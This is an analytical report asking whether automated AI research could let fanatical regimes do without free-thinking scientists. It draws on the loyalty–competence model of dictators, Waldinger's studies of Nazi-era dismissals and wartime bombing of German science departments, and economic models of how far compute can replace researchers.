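# Whether automated AI research would free fanatical regimes from needing free-thinking scientists

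## The claim and what it would have to show

A fanatical regime is a state whose rulers are certain of their ideology, treat part of humanity as an enemy and will use any means against it. Such regimes need science, above all for weapons, but they have a record of damaging it by firing, frightening or driving abroad free-thinking scientists, those who follow evidence even where it contradicts authority. This is one reason to expect fanatical regimes to fall behind open societies over time.

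Artificial intelligence puts that expectation in doubt. AI systems have begun to do scientific work, and a ruler who could run many copies of a capable artificial researcher might not care how many human researchers had left. Whether this would work depends on what scientists contribute to research, whether machines can contribute the same, whether a fanatical regime could get the machines, and whether the machines would do good work under its orders.

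### Which regimes count

Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, define ideological fanaticism by three traits, the "fanatical triad". The first is absolute certainty about facts and morals, as when Rudolf Hess declared that the Führer is always right. The second is a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". The third is a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. The most dangerous cases have all three. Althaus and colleagues point out that a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi views but revises them as evidence comes in, could still change his mind.

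Fanatical regimes are a much narrower class than authoritarian states. Authoritarianism is a way of organising power in which one leader or party rules but tolerates some private life, while fanaticism is a mindset that many dictators lack. In early 2026, Althaus and colleagues counted only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan under the Taliban as clearly fanatical authoritarian states. Together these have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its GDP.

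The question is worth asking despite those figures because a state's rulers can change. Germany, the Soviet Union and China all came under fanatical rule in the twentieth century, and the Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded. Most fanatical movements that won power did so by coup or revolution, so one could in principle capture a state that already had a large AI industry.

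### The epistemic penalty, and two old ways round it

Althaus and colleagues call the handicap an "epistemic penalty" (epistemic means relating to knowledge). Dogma slows science and technology, and eventually weakens a regime relative to societies that let people follow the evidence. One of their examples is the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to rapidly transform Chinese farming and industry, in which policies based on delusional ideas about agriculture killed around 30 million people. Another is Germany's wartime nuclear programme, which in their view failed partly because the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". A present-day example is the Taliban's repeated shutdowns of the internet across large areas of Afghanistan to prevent immorality.

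The three traits harm science in different ways. Certainty spoils results, because the regime rejects findings that contradict its doctrine. Hatred of the outgroup deprives the regime of scientists, as when Germany lost its Jewish scientists, some of whom then helped its enemies. The readiness to use any means partly helps the regime, since it can forbid its scientists to leave, as North Korea does and wartime Germany did.

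Even so, Nazi engineers built the V-2 rocket and Soviet physicists built nuclear weapons. Althaus and colleagues describe two ways in which fanatical regimes have managed this. One is pragmatic compartmentalization, in which the rulers allow undogmatic, empirical work in the fields that matter most for power and enforce the doctrine elsewhere. This helped the Soviet Union remain a superpower for decades despite a very inefficient economy. The other is theft from open societies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American-led Manhattan Project, passed comprehensive designs for the atomic bomb to the Soviets, so both methods contributed to the Soviet bomb. Today the obvious target for theft is an AI model.

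Neither method frees a regime from needing free-thinking scientists. An island of free inquiry works only if the people on it can report what they find, so the regime must keep people in its own weapons programme with the habits of mind it punishes everywhere else. Theft depends on someone else's free-thinking scientists, and the regime gets their work late and still needs people at home who understand it.

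### Research without the researchers

Althaus and colleagues stop at those two. They lean towards expecting AI to increase the epistemic penalty, because fanatics who force their AIs to conform may lose to rivals whose AIs seek the truth. The idea that AI could remove the penalty comes from writers discussing other regimes.

The blogger L Rudolf L made the general form of this claim in an essay on what becomes of money and power once AI can do most paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people. A revised version is part of the essay series The Intelligence Curse. L Rudolf L argues that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent, because talent is rare and hard to judge for anyone who lacks it, and because the best people often care about something other than money. A mathematician may love elegance, for example, and an entrepreneur may believe in a particular company. A good AI researcher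 would remove all of these obstacles, because anybody with enough chips could run copies of it. L Rudolf L extends the point to states. For the past few centuries, states have had a selfish reason to care about freedom, prosperity and education, because these made them stronger against other states, but that reason weakens once AI does the work.

L Rudolf L worries mainly that ordinary people will lose their leverage, and does not discuss fanatics. But the three obstacles fit a fanatical regime rather well. A ruler certain of a doctrine is a poor judge of physicists, has fewer to choose from after a purge, and cannot easily use money or threats to win over people who care most about finding things out. If L Rudolf L is right, such a ruler would gain more from artificial researchers than an open society would, because he has more trouble recruiting human ones. However, the essay says that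 AIs can be bought "within the bounds of their training", and if a regime uses a model that foreigners trained, the foreigners choose those bounds.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) comes closer to the claim, though it discusses autocracies in general. Von Knebel asks which advantages, possibly including innovation, have helped democracies outlast their rivals, and whether automation would remove them. Von Knebel argues that if AI systems come to drive most innovation, there is at first sight no good reason to think democracies would be better at it, and applies the same reasoning to military research.

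This is weaker support than it may seem, because von Knebel's examples are AI successes in protein folding, drug development and battery materials, where human scientists chose the problem and checked the answer. Von Knebel also assumes that AI would work equally well under any government. It is uncertain, too, whether democracies have the advantage in innovation that AI would supposedly remove. Von Knebel cites one study of 132 countries over 37 years that found autocracies generally less innovative in technology, and two others that found no such link. These studies compare democracies with autocracies of every kind, so they provide little evidence about the few regimes where dogma is strongest.

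### How an AI model is built

What it would mean for a regime to "have" an AI researcher depends on how people make and use these systems. A current model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Building and using a model takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the time to run them.

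- **Training** sets the numbers. The developers begin with random values and have the program predict the next piece of a text, across trillions of words, adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch of predictions so that later ones improve. They then train the model further on examples, ratings and tasks that a computer can mark, until it follows instructions and behaves roughly as they want. For a leading model this occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months.
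- **Experiments** show the developers how to train. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which change to the method will help, so researchers try many changes on small models, keep the few that work, and check that they still work at a larger size before paying for a full training run.
- **Running copies** is what happens when people use the finished model. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but every working copy occupies chips, so an organisation with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many copies.

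A regime that steals or downloads the file can therefore run copies without paying for the training or the experiments. To get a better model, however, it must steal again or do its own experiments and training. Automated AI research means giving that work to the running copies, which propose changes, write the code, run the tests and interpret the results. The copies then use chips that the tests also need.

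### The argument, step by step

Neither L Rudolf L nor von Knebel applies the idea to fanatical regimes. Doing so takes nine steps.

1. To keep its power, a state needs research, in weapons, in industry and increasingly in AI.
2. Research requires labour, skills that nobody has written down, honest judgement of results, and a good choice of problems. Until recently only human scientists could supply these.
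3. Fanatical regimes drive out or silence many of the scientists who supply them best.
4. AI systems can supply all of them, or soon will.
5. A fanatical regime can obtain such systems and the chips they need.
6. The systems still do good research once they serve the regime.
7. So a fanatical regime can do research without free-thinking scientists.
8. Rivals with the same AI gain little from having free-thinking scientists as well.
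9. So a fanatical regime does not fall behind for lack of them.

The first three steps restate the epistemic penalty. The new claim is in steps 4 to 6, and each could turn out to be partly true. If AI could supply the labour but not the judgement, the regime would still need some free-thinking scientists, perhaps a few hundred where it once needed many thousands. A small group is easier to watch, reward and confine.

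People are most likely to skip step 8. Von Knebel's conclusion that democracies would have no edge is a version of step 9, but the examples offered for it are relevant only to step 4.

### Absolute and relative dependence

Steps 7 and 9 concern different kinds of dependence on free-thinking scientists. A regime is absolutely dependent if it cannot do the research at all without them, and relatively dependent if it can do the research but falls behind rivals that have them.

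In an invented example, two countries make batteries for military drones. One has expelled its best chemists and the other has kept them. Before AI, the first country's batteries do not improve at all, which is absolute dependence. Then both countries acquire the same AI system, which by itself raises the energy a battery can store by 10% a year. In the second country, the chemists catch the system's mistakes and steer it away from dead ends, which raises the gain to 15% a year. After ten years, the first country's batteries store about 2.6 times as much energy as at the start (1.10 to the tenth power), and the second's store about 4.0 times as much (1.15 to the tenth power). The first country has escaped absolute dependence but is still relatively dependent, and its drones fall further behind each year. Both countries would improve at 10% only if the chemists added nothing.

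Which of the two matters more depends on the regime's aims. For bare survival, doing the research at all may be enough. North Korea has an economy of around $30 billion, and Althaus and colleagues argue that it gets away with abuse at home and belligerence abroad partly because its nuclear weapons deter intervention. A regime that hopes to conquer its neighbours, or to hold off richer ones that are still improving their weapons, has to worry about the gap. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists outside force among the things that have ended totalitarian regimes, along with internal resistance and gradual changes in values. Foreign armies brought down both Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge.

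Dogma is also only one reason fanatical states lag behind. On the figures Althaus and colleagues use, liberal democracies control roughly 75% of world GDP, 150 times the share of the three clearly fanatical states. If AI turned research into something that money and chips could buy, dogma would no longer hold those three back, but they would be competing on money and chips, where they are weakest. A fanatical government in a large, rich country would be in a much stronger position.

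### Why China comes in

The three clearly fanatical states offer little AI research to study. China offers a great deal, and Althaus and colleagues write that its government "systematically enforces ideological conformity". They do not class it as fanatical, writing that the Chinese Communist Party long ago replaced Mao's fanaticism with "pragmatic technocracy", government by officials who care about what works. This report therefore uses China only as evidence of how ideological control affects research and AI models.

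In the IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that loyalty is displacing competence in China and weakening the state's capacity to nurture frontier innovation. For example, he describes officials who chase crude indicators such as patent counts and so flood the registries with low-value filings. Any bureaucracy that rewards a number can produce that failure, whatever its ideology. The pressure to be politically reliable is more relevant to the claim about fanatical regimes.

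If fairly pragmatic control already harms research in China, harsher and more dogmatic control would probably harm it more. Thriving Chinese research would be weaker evidence that research can thrive under a fanatical regime, because China's rulers may be succeeding through a pragmatism that such a regime lacks.

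## What a regime loses when it drives scientists out

Rulers sometimes drive out able people because of doctrine, as when the Nazis expelled Jewish professors. Any ruler who fears a coup has another reason, whatever he believes, because able subordinates may turn against him. He has to choose between them and loyal subordinates who are less able, a choice that researchers who study dictatorships call the loyalty–competence trade-off.

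### Why a threatened ruler picks the less able adviser

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this trade-off in "Dictators and Their Viziers" (a vizier was a sultan's minister). Gehlbach, a political scientist, credits them with the first model of it in autocracies. In a 2013 Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two economists called it a "toy model", meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but isn't useful for precise forecasts. Their *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023) gives a later version.

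1. The ruler is sometimes in real danger and sometimes safe, and cannot tell which.
2. He appoints an adviser to find out, and can choose one of any ability. Every adviser notices real danger, but the less able ones also see danger where there is none.
3. The ruler follows the advice. If the adviser reports danger, the ruler pays for a costly defence that always works. If the adviser reports that all is well, the ruler saves the money, and he falls if the danger was real.
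4. The adviser would gain something if a challenger took over, perhaps a better post. He learns how much only after his appointment, and the ruler does not know the figure.
5. An adviser who sees signs of danger can report them or keep quiet. If he keeps quiet and the ruler falls, he collects his reward from the challenger. If the ruler was safe all along, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and punishes him.

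Ability makes the difference at the fifth step. The best adviser knows that the danger is real, so betrayal carries no risk for him. A poor adviser knows that many of his alarms are false, so betrayal is a gamble. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, given that the adviser has seen signs of it. Honesty earns him a wage *w*. Betrayal earns him the challenger's reward *R* with probability *p* and a punishment π with probability 1 − *p*. He therefore betrays the ruler only if

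*pR* − (1 − *p*)π > *w*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the danger is real one time in five, the wage is 1, and the punishment is a loss of 4 for the adviser.

| Adviser | Chance that his alarm is right | Reward needed to buy him | How often the ruler pays for the defence if the adviser is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises a false alarm | 100% | more than 1 | 20% of the time |
| Raises a false alarm in half of all safe periods | 33% | more than 11 | 60% of the time |
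| Always raises the alarm | 20% | more than 21 | always |

A challenger who can offer a reward of 5 can win over the first adviser but not the other two. But the first adviser is also the cheapest to employ while he stays honest, because the ruler pays for the defence only when he needs it. The ruler's choice depends on what would happen to him if he lost power. A ruler who expects a quiet retirement can risk employing the able adviser, but one who expects to be executed will put up with many false alarms from a less able one.

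Egorov and Sonin add that repression makes this worse over time. A ruler who has jailed or killed his opponents can expect the same from whoever replaces him, so he has more to lose and chooses even less able advisers, whose advice leads to worse decisions. They offer this to explain why long-serving dictators blunder into disastrous wars. They cite four empirical studies that confirm the trade-off, and they admit exceptions, such as Francisco Franco, who brought in competent economic reformers late in his rule.

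By this reasoning, fanatical rulers should be among the worst affected, since they use violence most freely. But the model is about advisers who can bring a ruler down, and a professor of chemistry usually cannot. It best fits weapons scientists, who can carry secrets to an enemy, and the officials whom the ruler puts in charge of science. It explains much less about why a regime would dismiss a harmless mathematician. The regime's hatred of its outgroup matters more in that case, as the German figures show. By historians' counts, about 87% of the dismissed chemists and 79% of the dismissed mathematicians were Jewish or of Jewish descent. The government dismissed the rest for their politics.

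### Two shocks to German science

Measuring what a country loses along with its scientists is difficult because good scientists, good laboratories and money tend to end up in the same places, so nobody can easily tell which of them makes a department strong. The economist Fabian Waldinger got around this by studying two disasters that hit some German and Austrian departments and spared others, for reasons that had little to do with how well the departments were doing. The fullest account is his 2012 draft, *Bombs, Brains, and Science*.

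On 7 April 1933, about two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university professors. The law applied to anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent. It at first exempted some people, including those who had been civil servants since 1914, but the government ended the exemptions in 1935 and extended the dismissals to Austria in 1938. By 1940 the universities had lost 15.0% of their physicists, 14.1% of their chemists and 18.7% of their mathematicians.

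The damage varied widely between departments. Göttingen lost 10 of its 16 mathematicians and 8 of its 20 physicists. Heidelberg lost 3 of its 5 mathematicians and no physicists.

The second shock was Allied bombing. Bombing directives never listed universities as targets, but bombers in the early 1940s were so inaccurate that they hit places almost at random. In 1941 only about a fifth of them got within five miles of their targets. A raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart that October also hit 25 other cities, some of them several hundred kilometres away. One department could lose its building and library while another in the same university lost nothing.

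Waldinger collected the names of 5,716 scientists in 105 physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. For each department and date, he counted the papers its members published in leading journals over about five years. He also made a second count that weighted the papers by how often other scientists cited them. He then tested whether departments that suffered a shock fell behind those that did not.

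The comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. For the dismissals, they did so between 1926 and 1931. The trends match less well for the bombing. The departments that were later bombed had already been improving, so the estimate may understate the damage.

### People against buildings

Losing 10% of its scientists, about one person in an average department, lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations. If departments' outputs followed a bell curve, that would move a department from the middle of the ranking to about 42nd from the bottom out of 100. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations.

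The loss of scientists also did longer-lasting damage than the bombing. Bombed departments had caught up by 1961, and by 1970 they were doing slightly better than the rest, perhaps because they had newer facilities. Departments that had lost people were still behind in 1980, almost 50 years after the first dismissals. The published article, Waldinger's *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), reports the same pattern.

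The fourfold gap between 0.2 and 0.05 is less certain than the difference in how long the effects lasted. Universities could move a bombed-out chemistry department into the physicists' building, so measuring damage department by department misses some of the harm. When Waldinger measured destruction across all of a university's science buildings, the effect in 1950 rose from 0.05 to 0.11, and correcting for errors in the damage records raised it to 0.13. By that last estimate, losing people was less than twice as harmful as losing buildings, at least at first. In every version, though, the bombed departments had recovered by 1970.

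Waldinger acknowledges that the bombed departments recovered partly because Germany paid to rebuild those in particular after the war. The result shows that a country can replace buildings if it pays for them, but not that scientists can do without them.

Waldinger estimates that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output in leading journals by 9,576 papers, or about a third, over the whole period to 1980. Bombing reduced output by about 6%. These totals may overstate the loss to Germany as a whole. If a talented young physicist avoided Göttingen after 1933 and went to Heidelberg, the comparison counts a loss at Göttingen even though the physicist was still working in Germany.

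Comparing departments can also understate the loss. It misses any harm the regime did to every department equally, for example by frightening people away from certain subjects. It also misses what other countries gained. Most of the dismissed scientists found posts abroad, many of them in the United States and Britain. A regime that worries about keeping pace with its rivals is set back both by losing scientists and by its rivals gaining them.

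### Star scientists

The dismissed scientists were much better than average. The 15% of physicists who lost their posts had received 64% of the citations to papers that German and Austrian university physicists published in the years just before 1933. In mathematics, the 18.7% who were dismissed had received 61.3% of the citations. The gap was smaller in chemistry, where the 14.1% who were dismissed had received 23.4%. Eleven of those dismissed had won or would later win a Nobel Prize, among them Albert Einstein, Max Born and Fritz Haber.

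Waldinger ranked scientists by the citations to their earlier work and estimated how much a department's research output fell when it lost one at each level. On average, losing a scientist lowered output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the long run. Losing one from the top 5% lowered it by between 0.7 and 1.6.

Waldinger found in separate work that the colleagues who stayed published as much after the star scientists left as they had before, which suggests that the stars had not made the people around them more productive.

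Departments that lost scientists went on to hire weaker ones. Before 1933, for example, the mathematician David Hilbert had helped bring Max Born to Göttingen, and Born then helped bring the experimental physicist James Franck. The Nazis dismissed both Born and Franck, which removed the reason for others of their standing to come. The affected departments also produced weaker PhD students, and German universities often hired their own graduates. By 1980 the departments had regained their former size, but their new hires were still weaker.

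A ruler can easily miss this cost. A minister who counted professors would have seen the gap close, but it takes a good scientist to see that the replacements are worse. L Rudolf L similarly argues that talent is hard to judge for those who lack it, but here the regime had itself removed many of the best judges.

### Scientists without foreign colleagues

A regime can also harm the scientists who stay by cutting them off from work done elsewhere. The best evidence comes from the First World War, which is studied in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018). After 1914 the war, and then an Allied boycott of German and Austrian scientists, disrupted visits, conferences and the exchange of journals between the two sides.

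Some scientists worked in fields where the most important recent papers came from abroad, and others in fields where they came from their own country. The war disrupted life for both groups, so comparing them suggests how much isolation itself harmed research. Those who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less research that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The drop was about twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3%.

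The war and the boycott were not attempts to enforce dogma, and a present-day regime could let its scientists read foreign papers while forbidding them to travel. The finding applies most directly to rulers who cut the connection themselves, as the Taliban have done with the internet. It also suggests that keeping talented people at home by force preserves only part of their value, because some of that value came from reading the latest work of the best people elsewhere.

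### Physics under Stalin

Soviet physics is the strongest case on the other side, because it shows that able scientists can do excellent work under terror. In November 1937 Stalin's secret police executed Lev Shubnikov, a pioneer of low-temperature physics, on trumped-up charges of treason, according to Physics Today's *The life and fate of a Soviet physicist* (2010). The next April they arrested the theorist Lev Landau. Pyotr Kapitsa, the country's best-known experimental physicist, thought that fear of saying anything unexpected had immobilised Soviet scientists, according to The New York Review of Books. Yet Kapitsa had just discovered that very cold liquid helium flows without friction. He got Landau out of prison, Landau worked out the theory behind this, and both eventually won Nobel Prizes. Physics Today's *Science and democracy* calls the Soviet Union "a physics powerhouse" and concludes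 that science can flourish without democracy.

The pressure on physicists was less steady than this suggests. Kanayama, a historian, argues that the ideologues who attacked leading physicists had little organisation except during the few years of the Great Terror, and that physicists looked for ways to describe their theories that would fit Marxist philosophy. Soviet geneticists fared worse. Stalin's state also kept most of its physicists inside the country, while Hitler's expelled a group that had produced most of the best-cited work. Kapitsa was hardly obedient. He wrote to the premier, Vyacheslav Molotov, to protest at a newspaper attack on a mathematician, and Molotov sent the letter back marked "not needed". So the Soviet Union got its good physics from free-thinking scientists, whom it frightened and confined but still needed. We can't tell how much better the physics would have been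 without the purges, because there is no spared group for comparison.

### How far the 1930s result carries over

Waldinger doubted how well the German figures apply to present-day research. In a summary for general readers, *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (2012), he pointed out that science has come to rely much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators. A physics department in 1931 needed rooms, a library and some instruments, whereas an AI laboratory needs thousands of costly chips, and losing them would stop most of its work.

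*The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) covers about a hundred fires, floods and similar accidents at research institutions in Europe and North America. It compares 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. After an accident, the average laboratory head published 16% fewer papers, and the loss was still there 20 years later.

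Whether this contradicts Waldinger depends on what the accident destroyed. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again recovered within about two years. The lasting harm came from losing things they had made themselves over time, such as instruments of their own design or specially bred organisms. In a 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, one scientist lost genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

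A country can replace its chips if somebody will sell it new ones, but a laboratory's own code, data and experimental records are closer to the genetic strains. The modern evidence is therefore roughly consistent with the main German finding that a country can recover what it can buy but largely cannot recover what its scientists have built up over the years. It also makes the distinction between people and equipment less clear than Waldinger's figures suggest, because some of the most valuable equipment is the product of years of a scientist's work.

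A harder problem is that the study measures only the effect of small changes, comparing departments that lost some of their people or buildings while everything else stayed much the same. It does not show what would happen if a regime lost most of its good scientists and then spent a hundred times as much on equipment. In the 1930s that spending could not have replaced the scientists, because buildings and equipment could not do research on their own. But chips that run an AI researcher can do some of the work that Waldinger attributed to people, and working out how much requires present-day estimates of how well compute replaces researchers.

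AI would also make the damage less lasting. German departments stayed weak for decades because good scientists go where other good scientists are, and a regime cannot restore a department's reputation by decree. A copy of an AI model runs wherever there are chips, regardless of which scientists have left. It might also be both able and loyal, which would spare the ruler the vizier problem of having to choose between the two, though that depends on how enforcing loyalty affects its abilities.

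How much of the loss AI would make up for depends on which scientists it can match. An AI as good as an average professor would make up for the departures that each set a German department back by 0.2 standard deviations. Losing someone like Born or Franck set a department back by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, and only an AI of their quality would make up for that.

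## How far compute can replace researchers

To estimate how well compute replaces researchers, economists use a production function, a formula that relates output to the amounts of several inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted one to AI research. AI research suits this method because its two main inputs are people and compute, and it matters more than most fields because a regime can use better AI in its other research.

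### A formula for AI research

Whitfill and Wu describe the speed of progress by the equation

Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

- *A* is the quality of a lab's algorithms, meaning how much the lab gets out of each chip. Ȧ is the rate at which *A* rises.
- *F* is research effort, which depends on *K* and *L*.
- *K* is research compute, the chips that test ideas.
- *L* is labour, the thinking that goes into having ideas, writing the code and interpreting the results.
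- φ determines whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.
- λ allows for duplication. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed, because teams working side by side repeat each other's work.
- θ is a constant that sets the scale.

Research effort itself has the form

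F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which matters most for a regime short of scientists. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output. At 0 they work like lorries and drivers, where extra lorries without drivers deliver nothing. At exactly 1 the formula simplifies to the Cobb–Douglas form, F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

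AI researchers come in through *L*. Suppose somebody builds an AI that can do everything a human researcher does, and that one copy needs an amount *c* of compute to run. Then

L = H + AK′/c

where *H* is the number of human researchers and *K′* is the compute that runs copies, as distinct from the compute that tests ideas. Better algorithms raise *A*, so the same chips run more copies, and the copies then improve the algorithms further.

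This formula treats each AI copy as equal to one researcher and all researchers as equally good, so it doesn't account for exceptional scientists like Born or Franck. It shows what would follow if AI could do all of a researcher's work, but not whether AI can.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Over the past decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by using much more compute per employee. If σ were 2, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute would go with about 20% more research compute per employee. Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

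The estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the biggest current models, because a trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one. They replaced *K* with the number of such experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it used for training. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The margin of error easily includes zero, the lowest value possible in theory, so the result in effect means that extra compute cannot replace researchers, just as extra lorries cannot replace drivers.

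The two estimates conflict because they measure the price of compute differently. In both, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. One estimate uses the price of a single calculation, which fell steeply. By that measure, the companies shifted their spending toward compute as it got cheaper, as one would expect if chips can replace people. The other uses the price of a near-full-size experiment, which rose faster than wages because models grew so quickly. For example, if calculations became ten times cheaper but the largest model needed a hundred times as many, a full-size experiment would cost ten times as much. By that measure, the companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not use people instead.

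Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. Raw compute is backed by better data, but adding the size of the training runs to the calculation changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

The data are weak in either case. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute each spent on research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that comes from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a serious problem for the experiments version, because if the ratio never changes, every company could run the same number of full-size experiments every year, and the calculation depends almost entirely on changes in headcount. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The headcounts include all employees, even salespeople, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements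 and websites such as Glassdoor.

The estimate of 2.58 also changes substantially when Whitfill and Wu vary the method. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. Using only the years from 2020 gives 1.49, with a margin of error that easily includes 1. Whitfill and Wu call their results similar in all these checks, which is true of the estimates near zero but overstated for the others.

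A year later the same two economists co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which describes the 2025 findings as inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments. That puts the ratio of experiment to training compute at nine to one, where Whitfill and Wu had assumed one to three. The error would not bias their results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle how far compute can replace researchers by giving teams random amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, by asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

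### Ten researchers against one

σ could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to 2.6, so the table gives a fanatical regime's research effort as a share of its rival's for different values of σ in three cases. In the first, each side has 10 units of research compute, but the rival has 10 researchers while the regime, after its purges, has 1. In the second, each side also gets 100 AI researchers, each as good as a person. In the third, the regime has only a tenth of the rival's compute, and so can run only 10 AI researchers. Compute and labour have equal weights (γ = 0.5) in all three.

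| Elasticity | No AI, equal compute | 100 AI researchers each, equal compute | Regime has a tenth of the compute and 10 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 93% | 10% |
| 1 | 32% | 96% | 10% |
| Near 0 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Without AI, the regime is badly off at every elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers, though less so if chips are good at replacing people. Once both sides have 100 AI researchers, having nine fewer people hardly matters, because the regime has 101 researchers against its rival's 110.

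The regime also gains far more from the AI than the rival does. Its research effort rises about tenfold at all three elasticities. The rival's rises fivefold at an elasticity of 2.58, about threefold at 1, and not at all near zero, where 10 units of compute can occupy only 10 researchers. This fits L Rudolf L's argument about the difficulty of buying talent, when applied to fanatics.

In the last column, the regime has a tenth of the rival's compute and a tenth of its researchers, human and artificial, so it has a tenth of the rival's research effort at any elasticity. Bringing its scientists back would barely help, because the regime now depends on compute instead of talent. With all 10 human researchers but still a tenth of the compute, it would reach 17% of the rival's effort at an elasticity of 2.58, 13% at 1, and 10% near zero.

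A regime that does less research than its rival can progress faster than its share of the effort suggests, because later improvements are harder to find and the regime is still looking for the easier ones. If its effort stays at a constant fraction *f* of the rival's, the quality of its algorithms settles at *f* to the power λ/(1 − φ), times the rival's. Cunningham and colleagues put that exponent at about 1, since algorithms and research inputs have both been growing roughly threefold a year. A regime with a tenth of the rival's effort would then have algorithms a tenth as efficient, which would put it about two years behind at threefold growth. At 32% of the rival's effort it would be about one year behind, and at 93% about three weeks.

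These lags are rough estimates and assume that both sides' AI researchers are equally good. A regime that had to rely on its own inferior algorithms could run fewer copies on each chip and would fall further behind. But a three-week lag would be a small setback for a regime that had driven out nine in ten of its scientists.

### Tasks that only people can do

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that having more researchers can't always make up for having worse ones. If it could, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and the same goes for copies of a mediocre AI.

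Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can. AI can improve by taking over more tasks or by doing more work per chip on the tasks it already does. Tadepalli calls the first capability and the second efficiency.

In the simplest case, the regime has the same AI and compute as its rival but a tenth of the people, and tasks combine in a Cobb–Douglas function. If a tenth of the work is human-only, the regime's research effort is 0.1^0.1, or 79%, of the rival's. If half is human-only, it is 0.1^0.5, or 32%.

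Cobb–Douglas is fairly kind to the regime, because it lets plenty of AI work make up for too little human work. If the tasks are stronger complements, the regime does worse. A brilliant set of experiments is not much use if nobody can tell which of the results to believe. Tadepalli uses an elasticity between tasks of 0.61, so that research effort is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

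where α is the share of tasks that AI can do, *X* is the number of AI researchers, *L* here means human researchers only, and ρ is (σ − 1)/σ as before. With 10 people on the rival's side, 1 on the regime's, and the same number of AI researchers on each, the regime's share of the rival's effort comes out as follows.

| Share of work that only people can do | 1,000 AI researchers each | 10,000 AI researchers each | Unlimited AI researchers |
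|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| 1% | 95% | 81% | 10% |

Along each row, the regime falls further behind as both sides get more AI. The AI researchers finish their tasks faster, but the research still has to wait for people to finish theirs. With a tenth of the work left to people, one human researcher can support at most the output of about 370 researchers, no matter how many AI copies are running. The rival has ten human researchers and the regime has one, so with unlimited AI the regime gets exactly a tenth of the rival's output.

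Moving down a column helps the regime a great deal, so its prospects depend on whether the share of human-only work shrinks faster than the number of AI researchers grows.

Tadepalli's figures suggest that it might. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that an AI completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. At that pace, the human-only share of research would fall to about 8% of its starting size in a year. If it started at 50% of all research work, it would end at about 4%. However, Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more compute. With compute fixed, the human-only share would fall to about 31% of its starting size in a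 year, or from 50% to about 16% of all research work.

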